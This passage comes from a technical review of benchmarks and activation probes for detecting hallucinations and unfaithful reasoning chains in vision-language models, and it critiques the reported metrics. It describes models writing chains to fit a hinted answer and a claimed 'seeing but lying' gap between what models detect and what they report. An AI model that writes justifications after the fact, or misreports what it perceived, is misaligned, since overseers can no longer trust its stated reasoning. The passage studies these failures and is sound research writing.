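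repeat ratio = answers that stayed the same / all answers that went from right to wrong

Choosing at random among three wrong options would give a ratio of 33%. The observed ratios are much higher, and Yu and colleagues suspect that the models partly rely on memory of the original questions.

For the large majority of questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer depended on the edited part of the image, despite its ratio of 86.4%. That ratio excludes the questions it got right. Gemini answered 82.8% of the edited questions correctly, and since the original answer is always wrong after the edit, it can have repeated the old answer on at most 17.2% of them.

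The repeated answers don't have to come from memory either. A model that overlooks a few streaks of water will give the same answer as before, even if it has never seen the question. The perception questions suggest that models often do overlook details, though the scores make the problem look worse than it is, because each question has four statements and misjudging one makes the whole answer wrong.

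The edits can also make a question easier. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 14 points in the "creativity" category after editing. The average fall in accuracy therefore reflects both the changed evidence and changes in difficulty.

VFaith scores the answers and ignores what the chains claim. This limits what it can establish about process faithfulness. Suppose someone edits the cups photograph so that the fallen cup stands up, which changes the correct answer from two to three. There are four possible results:

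| The chain describes the cup as | Answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Upright | Three | The model noticed the edit and used it |
| Fallen | Three | The answer did not come from the written steps |
| Upright | Two | The model noticed the edit but did not use it |
| Fallen | Two | The model overlooked the edit or relied on memory |

Based on answers alone, VFaith would count the first two results as successes and the last two as failures. The second result would get full credit even though it is the clearest sign of an unfaithful process. A judge model could check for this result by reading the reasoning chains for both versions of each image.

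### SPD-Faith Bench: known differences between two images

Lv and colleagues do examine what models write about edited images. SPD-Faith Bench has 3,000 pairs of photographs that differ only by known edits, in which an object changes colour, moves or disappears. Of these pairs, 2,000 have one difference and the other 1,000 have two to five.

For the pairs with one difference, each model answers separately whether the pictures are the same and whether they are different. A model contradicts itself if it answers "yes" to both questions. GPT-4o did so for 5.0% of the easy pairs and 22.8% of the hard ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 for 16.5% and 37.5%. In these cases, the wording of the question affects the answer more than the pictures do, even if each explanation looks plausible by itself.

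A low contradiction rate can mean that a model missed the differences between the images. The rate for Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 23.0% on easy pairs to 12.2% on hard ones, apparently because it called 90.1% of the hard pairs identical.

For the pairs with several differences, a model first states how many there are. The next prompt repeats the model's own number and has it describe that many. If it counted three, for example, the prompt states that there are three differences and asks it to find them. Two of the measures are:

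- **Difference sensitivity** is a score for the count. If there are m differences and the model reports n, the score is 1 − |n − m| / m, or 0 if that is negative.
- **Difference reasoning faithfulness** is the share of the described differences that match a real one, with GPT-4o as the judge.

GLM-4.5V, an open model, scored 92.5% on the first measure and 58.3% on the second. Lv and colleagues call this pattern "seeing but lying" because they think the model detects the differences but does not report them faithfully.

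The gap is real, but it does not show that the model detected one thing and wrote another, because a model can count differences without identifying any of them. The formula would give a model that always answered "three" a score between 69% and 77% on this set, without the model using the pictures at all.

The published scores are also unlikely to use this formula. Another measure in the benchmark gives 1 for an exactly correct count and 0 otherwise. If the formula were used, no model could score higher on that measure than on difference sensitivity, but five of the twelve models do. Elsewhere, Lv and colleagues define difference sensitivity as how often a model notices any difference at all. Under either definition, GLM-4.5V's score of 92.5% is not the share of changes it identified.

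The benchmark's recall figures come closer to that share. They measure how many of the real changes a model reported with the right type (such as a change of colour) or the right kind of object. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Difference sensitivity | Recall by type | Recall by object | Reasoning faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V | 92.5 | 55.9 | 57.2 | 58.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 90.1 | 51.8 | 48.8 | 44.8 |
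| GPT-4o | 82.0 | 48.8 | 44.4 | 39.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.7 | 52.3 | 48.7 | 40.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.5 | 42.3 | 39.1 | 38.2 |

GLM-4.5V missed more than 40% of the changes by either recall measure, so ordinary failures of perception could explain much of its low faithfulness score. The second prompt may also lead the model to invent a difference in place of one it missed. Suppose a pair has three differences, and the model correctly estimates three but can locate only two. Because the prompt requires three, it makes one up. Its difference sensitivity is 100% and its faithfulness is 67%, even though it correctly described both differences it saw.

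Faithfulness in this benchmark therefore means agreement with the known edits, which is still a form of visual faithfulness. The contradictory answers to "same" and "different" are better evidence about the reasoning process, because the verdict changes even though the images do not.

### When the answer shapes the steps

Another experiment by Lv and colleagues comes closer to detecting justifications written after the fact. They added hints to questions from four existing benchmarks. On MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, one type of hint raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 33.5% to 69.9%, and another raised it to 83.2%. Lv and colleagues describe the hints as short cues or format changes that add no new information, but such large gains make more sense if the hints contained the answer, as the one in their printed example does.

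In that example, the model receives a target answer, then misreads values from the image and makes arithmetic mistakes so that its chain reaches the target. This shows that hallucinated steps can result from the answer, even when the chain looks like a calculation from the picture. Ma and colleagues infer the opposite causal direction from their correlation. The example does not show how often models work backward from an answer without a hint.

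Lv and colleagues also covered random parts of the images, and accuracy fell only slightly even with up to 75% of an image hidden. Some questions can probably be answered from their text alone, and others may sometimes need only the visible quarter of the image. On such questions, a model could describe the full image perfectly in its chain without needing the description to answer.

### What a false step or a flawless chain implies

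The cups chain can combine visual and process faithfulness in four ways:

| Chain | True of the image? | Did the answer come from the steps? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original five steps | Yes | Yes | Two (right) |
| The same steps, written to fit a guess | Yes | No | Two (right) |
| Variant A: miscount at the start | No | Yes | Three (wrong) |
| Miscount, but the answer was read off the photograph | No | No | Two (right) |

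A detector that compares steps with the image can separate the top two rows from the bottom two, but not the first row from the second, because their words are identical. A dependency graph like EngJudge's cannot separate them either, because it represents only the written argument.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the check. The miscount in the last row is harmless to someone who only wants the answer, and a detector that treats it as a sign of a wrong answer raises a false alarm. A false finding is harmful to a doctor who reads the chain as a description of a scan, even if the diagnosis is right. The guess in the second row is the more serious problem for someone who wants to know whether the model will be reliable on the next photograph, even though every step is true.

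The most direct test would be to change "there are five cups" to "there are six cups", delete everything after it and have the model continue with the same photograph. If the answer changes, the model can use that step. If it doesn't, the model may not be using its written count, or it may have recounted the cups and corrected the error. The new steps would often show which, since a model that recounts may write "actually, there are five".

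HIVE changes a caption, VFaith changes the image, and SPD-Faith Bench changes the wording of the question. Earlier experiments with corrected chains and reference observations did replace parts of the reasoning, but mostly with true text. They therefore show that models benefit from correct steps, not that they follow false ones.

The direct test also takes a lot of computation. A model's answers vary from run to run, so a single changed answer proves little. Checking a short chain of five steps would take 200 runs, with 20 continuations of the original and 20 of the altered version for each step.

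## Detecting errors from internal states during reasoning

Changing a reasoning step and rerunning the model shows how it works only indirectly, through its answers. Anyone who has the model's weights can instead record its activations, the vectors its layers compute for every word it reads or writes. A probe is a small classifier that estimates from these activations whether the text is wrong.

To build a probe, researchers run the model on many questions, save the activations, label each answer or step as right or wrong, and train the classifier to predict the labels. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the activation vector h by a learned weight, adds up the results (written w·h) and a constant b, and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1:

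score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

Detecting errors from internal states can work without a judge model because activations contain information that the text lacks. Suppose a VLM writes "there are five cups" about two photographs. It gave "five" a probability of 95% for the first photograph, but for the second it gave "five" 45% and "six" 40%. The activations differ even though the sentences are identical. A probe takes very little extra compute to run, since the model computes the activations anyway. It has less information to use when the model is confidently wrong, because a VLM that firmly mistakes five cups for six may be in much the same state as one that is shown six.

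### Three stages of a yes-or-no answer

In *Anatomy of a Lie*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) look for warning signs at three stages of a VLM's answer. They call their measures probes, but these use the probabilities of possible next words rather than activations. The VLM first describes the image briefly, then answers yes or no. In one example, the model Idefics2 has to say whether a picture contains a motorcycle. It writes that a motorcycle is parked there, then correctly answers "No".

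Each stage has its own measure:

- **Perception:** At each word of the description, the method adds up the probabilities of 16 hedging expressions, such as "probably" and "might". If the total is p, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 0 when p is 0 and 1 when p is 50%. "Perceptual entropy" is the average over the description.
- **Inference:** "Inferential conflict" is log P(answer, given image and description) − log P(answer, given description only). The second probability comes from running the model on the same text without the image.
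- **Decision:** "Decision entropy" measures how evenly the model divides its probability between the possible answers. A 50–50 split between yes and no gives 1, and a 90–10 split gives 0.47.

Perceptual entropy is narrower than its name suggests because it can miss uncertainty between words that aren't hedges. For example, it can stay at 0 when the model gives "five" and "six" similar probabilities.

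Inferential conflict is more useful here because it tests whether the answer depends on the written description. Suppose "No" has a probability of 80% in the motorcycle example, but only 2% once the image is removed. The conflict is log 40, or about 3.7. A model that miscounts the cups in writing but gets the right answer from the photograph should also score high. However, the measure would miss true steps written to fit a guess, because they support the answer with or without the image. A high value also doesn't always indicate a fault, since a brief description may omit the object in question, in which case the model should go back to the image.

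The three measures turn each answer into a point in a three-dimensional space. Xiong and colleagues take the points for correctly answered questions and fit a Gaussian mixture model, which describes them as several overlapping bell-shaped clouds (five to eight, depending on the VLM). The anomaly score of a new answer is:

anomaly score = −log(density of the clouds at its point)

Each tenfold drop in density adds 2.3 to the score. The method needs questions with known answers, but no labelled hallucinations. Xiong and colleagues also try to remove lucky guesses from the calibration data, but the rules they published cover only "yes" answers, so the motorcycle answer would stay in as an example of normal behaviour.

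The table compares the anomaly score with a trained probe on the hardest part of POPE and on MME, a broader set of yes-or-no questions. All figures are AUROC in percent.

| VLM | POPE: anomaly score | POPE: probe | MME: anomaly score | MME: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 91.0 | 78.7 | 85.1 | 76.2 |
| Idefics2 | 94.7 | 89.8 | 84.1 | 79.1 |
| Qwen2-VL | 77.6 | 76.2 | 72.3 | 74.1 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 76.8 | 71.0 |

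The anomaly score outperforms the probe in seven of the eight comparisons, although the probe was simple and used the activations at a single word. Combining the stages helps, as each measure alone reached only about 75–78% for Idefics2 on POPE.

The method is weaker on Qwen2-VL and DeepSeek-VL2 because these models often hallucinate with high confidence, and the hallucinations lie among the normal points. For Qwen2-VL on POPE, a simpler measure of uncertainty had an AUROC of 40.9%, which is below chance, so the model's uncertainty tended to be lower when it hallucinated. Xiong and colleagues also mixed hallucinations into the calibration data. With 30% contamination, the AUROC for Idefics2 stayed above 91%, while LLaVA's fell noticeably.

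Only perceptual entropy works on open-ended text, since the other two measures rely on a yes-or-no answer. It was higher for captions with hallucinations than for those without in all four VLMs. But the labels came from CHAIR, which often mistakes hedged mentions for hallucinations, so a measure of hedging will partly agree with those labels even if it doesn't detect hallucinations.

The method can identify which stage contains an error, but not which step. In the cups chain, it would count every step before the final answer as perception, including the subtraction, and its average would combine the miscount with all the other steps.

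### Is this step wrong, or has the chain gone wrong?

*Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) scores each step as the model writes it, but only for text. It uses two labels, one for whether the current step introduces false or unsupported content and one for whether the chain so far has gone wrong. The table applies both labels to a reasoning chain about cups in which the model corrects itself.

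| Step | Is the step wrong? | Has the chain gone wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| There are six cups. | Yes | Yes |
| Two are blue. | No | Yes |
| One of the others lies on its side. | No | Yes |
| Wait, there are five cups. | No | No |
| Removing the blue cups leaves three. | No | No |
| Two stand upright. | No | No |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled about 200,000 reasoning steps written by three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each. Experts reviewed a 5% sample and agreed with more than 96% of the labels. Claude received the correctness of each final answer, and the chain label at the last step had to match it. If errors cancel out and the chain reaches the right answer by luck, the last label would have to mark the chain as recovered even though its reasoning was never corrected.

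Mistakes in the answer key can also cause mistakes in the labels. In one printed puzzle, the question is who finished second-to-last, and one of the given facts is that the golfer Mya did. The model correctly answers Mya, but the answer in the key is Dan, so Claude had to find the point where the chain went wrong. The chain does contradict itself repeatedly, so many of its labels may still be fair.

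### How the two scores work

Lu and colleagues treat each sentence as a step and average the activations of its words, giving the last word about 2.7 times the weight of the first. They leave earlier sentences out of the average because the newest of 20 equally long sentences would contribute only 5% to it. The earlier text still affects the result, since a language model's activations at each word depend on everything before it.

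One probe uses this average, h, to calculate the step score. A second probe uses both h and the step score to calculate the chain score:

chain score = g(h, step score)

The function g is the trained second probe. No formula uses the previous chain score to compute the next one, so any information about earlier mistakes has to come from the activations.

Two features of the training link the scores over time. Errors at the last step count extra, which pushes the chain score to match the final outcome. There is also a penalty for missed alarms:

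penalty = (step score − chain score)² × (step score)², if the step score is higher; otherwise 0

If the step score is 0.9 and the chain score is 0.4, the penalty is 0.20. If the scores are swapped, there is no penalty, because a chain can still be wrong after a sound step.

| Model | Final answers wrong (%) | Step AUROC | Chain AUROC, all steps | Chain AUROC, last step | Accuracy, last step (%) |
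|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.5 | 87.8 | 87.3 | 72.7 | 78.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.6 | 86.7 | 88.0 | 81.1 | 76.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 48.3 | 93.3 | 88.0 | 92.2 | 87.5 |

The step scores are good, about 3 to 6 points higher than those of a probe that averages the whole chain. The accuracy on final answers is less impressive for Llama, since a detector that called every answer wrong would be right about 73.5% of the time. Llama's chain AUROC also drops by almost 15 points at the last step, possibly because chains tend to go wrong as they get longer. A detector can then do well across all steps partly by giving later steps higher scores, but this doesn't help when every chain is scored at its last step. The DeepSeek model has no such drop, so position cannot be the whole explanation.

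### Early and late errors

Lu and colleagues divided Llama's reasoning chains into thirds to see where step-level error detection works best. AUROC fell from about 89% in the first third to 82% in the last, and accuracy fell from about 89% to 74%. They think new errors are harder to distinguish once a lot of context has built up. Inherited errors may add to the difficulty because they are hard to label consistently.

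F1 moved the other way, from below 35% to nearly 78%. Wrong steps are more common late in a chain, and the share that the probe caught rose from about a third to more than 80%. (The early figures do not quite fit together. The reported precision of about 74% and recall of 31–34% would give an F1 of about 45%.)

Missing two thirds of the early errors is a serious weakness because an early error can spoil everything that depends on it. But the higher AUROC shows that the probe is better at ranking errors above sound steps among early steps than among late ones. Most of the missed errors probably score higher than sound steps but below the fixed threshold of 0.5. A lower threshold for early steps would catch more of them but would also raise more false alarms.

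The chain score also rises faster than it falls. In one example, a model is asked when the person who wrote "I think, therefore I am" lived. It digresses to Descartes' birthplace and invents a town, and the chain score climbs from 0.22 to 0.88. The model then returns to the question and gives the correct dates, but the score is still 0.71 at the last step, so the detector would reject a correct answer.

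A dependency graph would handle this case better, because the dates do not depend on the birthplace. The chain label treats the whole text as one state, either sound or unsound, much like EngJudge's strict chain, but it allows recovery.

### Predicting errors before the first word

In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) try to predict, before a VLM writes anything, whether it will hallucinate. They trained probes on activations from three places: the part of the VLM that processes the image, the last image patch in the language model, and the last word of the question. They used 10,000 questions from six benchmarks and had GPT-4 label the answers of eight VLMs. GPT-4's labels matched the consensus of three people on 97% of 200 examples.

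The internal state at the last word of the question worked best for seven of the eight VLMs, probably because the model has processed both the image and the question by then. The average AUROC there was 87.3%, and the best models reached about 93%. Image features alone averaged 69.4%.

Some of this performance may come from recognising question types. Hallucination rates ranged from about 6% to 47% across eight subject areas, so a probe can do well just by giving high scores to questions from areas with high rates. Within each area, the average AUROC was lower than the overall 87.3%, at 86.3% for recognising attributes, 69.4% for knowledge and identity, and 45.6% for time and video. The image-only results also suggest this, since these features reached 78.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B even though they contain no information about the question.

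HALP cannot identify a faulty step because it runs before the model writes any steps. It could still help decide which questions to refuse, send to a stronger model or check more carefully. The probe takes 10–15 milliseconds, less than 1% of the time needed to write a typical answer.

### A shortcut: position in the text

*Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests what such detectors respond to. It studies hallucinated objects in captions of 5,000 photographs, using seven scores that need no trained classifier. Two use only output probabilities, and the other five use activations or attention.

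They compared these detectors with a rule that treats later words in the caption as more suspect, ignoring the image and the caption's meaning. Averaged over six VLMs, the rule had an AUROC of 79.7%, while the best detector reached 81.3%.

To test whether the detectors rely on an object's position, Chen and colleagues deleted the sentences before the object, which moved it towards the start. They also replaced those sentences with uninformative text, which kept its position roughly the same. Comparing the two edits shows how much of the change in a score comes from position alone. The last column gives this share for LLaVA-1.5-13B.

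| Detector | What it measures | Average AUROC (%) | Share due to position |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAR | Attention to the image | 81.3 | 93% |
| PAS | Attention to earlier words of the caption | 81.2 | 98% |
| GLSim | Similarity of the word to the image and the prompt | 79.5 | 67% |
| IC | How well the image patches predict the word | 76.2 | None |
| CL | Similarity of the word to the image patches | 73.2 | 20% |

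The shortcut also makes some detectors insensitive to the image. When Chen and colleagues replaced each photograph with a blank grey image but kept the captions, SVAR and PAS performed almost as well as before on LLaVA-1.5-13B. IC and the two probability-based scores fell to chance or below, as scores that depend on the image should.

Results also depend on the prompt. Small changes in wording made little difference, but when LLaVA was prompted to describe the smallest or least obvious things first, hallucinations appeared earlier in the captions. SVAR and PAS then did little better than chance.

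Detection performance also depends on the model. CL had an AUROC of 86.7% on InstructBLIP and 53.9% on Gemma 4. The reliance on position persisted on a second photo set, but the detectors needed new settings. For Qwen3-VL, SVAR's best layer range moved from 2–21 to 10–35.

Combining all seven scores with position raised the AUROC for LLaVA-1.5-13B from 83% to 89%, so some of the signals add information.

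Chen and colleagues did not test trained probes or reasoning chains, but a probe could learn the same positional shortcut wherever later steps are more often wrong. In variant A of the cups chain, such a probe would give the original miscount a lower error score than the correct subtractions that follow from it, because the miscount comes first. Lu and colleagues' probe cannot rely only on position, since it also separates right from wrong steps within each third of a chain. But they did not compare it with a rule based on position, so it is unknown how much the probe relies on position, if at all.

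### From a warning to a repair

These methods suit developers better than outside users. Probes require access to activations, which proprietary models generally do not provide. Xiong and colleagues' method needs less access, but it still requires detailed word probabilities and a second run without the image.

Probes also depend on the text-based checks they might replace. Their training labels come from Claude, GPT-4 or an answer key, so a probe can learn the systematic mistakes in those labels. Labels from sampled continuations, like VisualPRM's, would avoid the judge model but contain errors of their own.

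Even when a probe correctly flags a step, its score does not explain the error. Suppose the step "Removing the blue cups leaves four" gets a score of 0.9. The score does not show whether the subtraction or the count it uses is wrong, or which step contains the count. A judge model could investigate each flagged step, which would take less computation than judging every step. But if the probe misses two thirds of the early errors, as Lu and colleagues' did at the usual threshold, the judge would never directly examine the steps that contain them.

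Detection may be harder still for perception steps, on which the internal-state detectors in Uppaal and colleagues' comparison did poorly.
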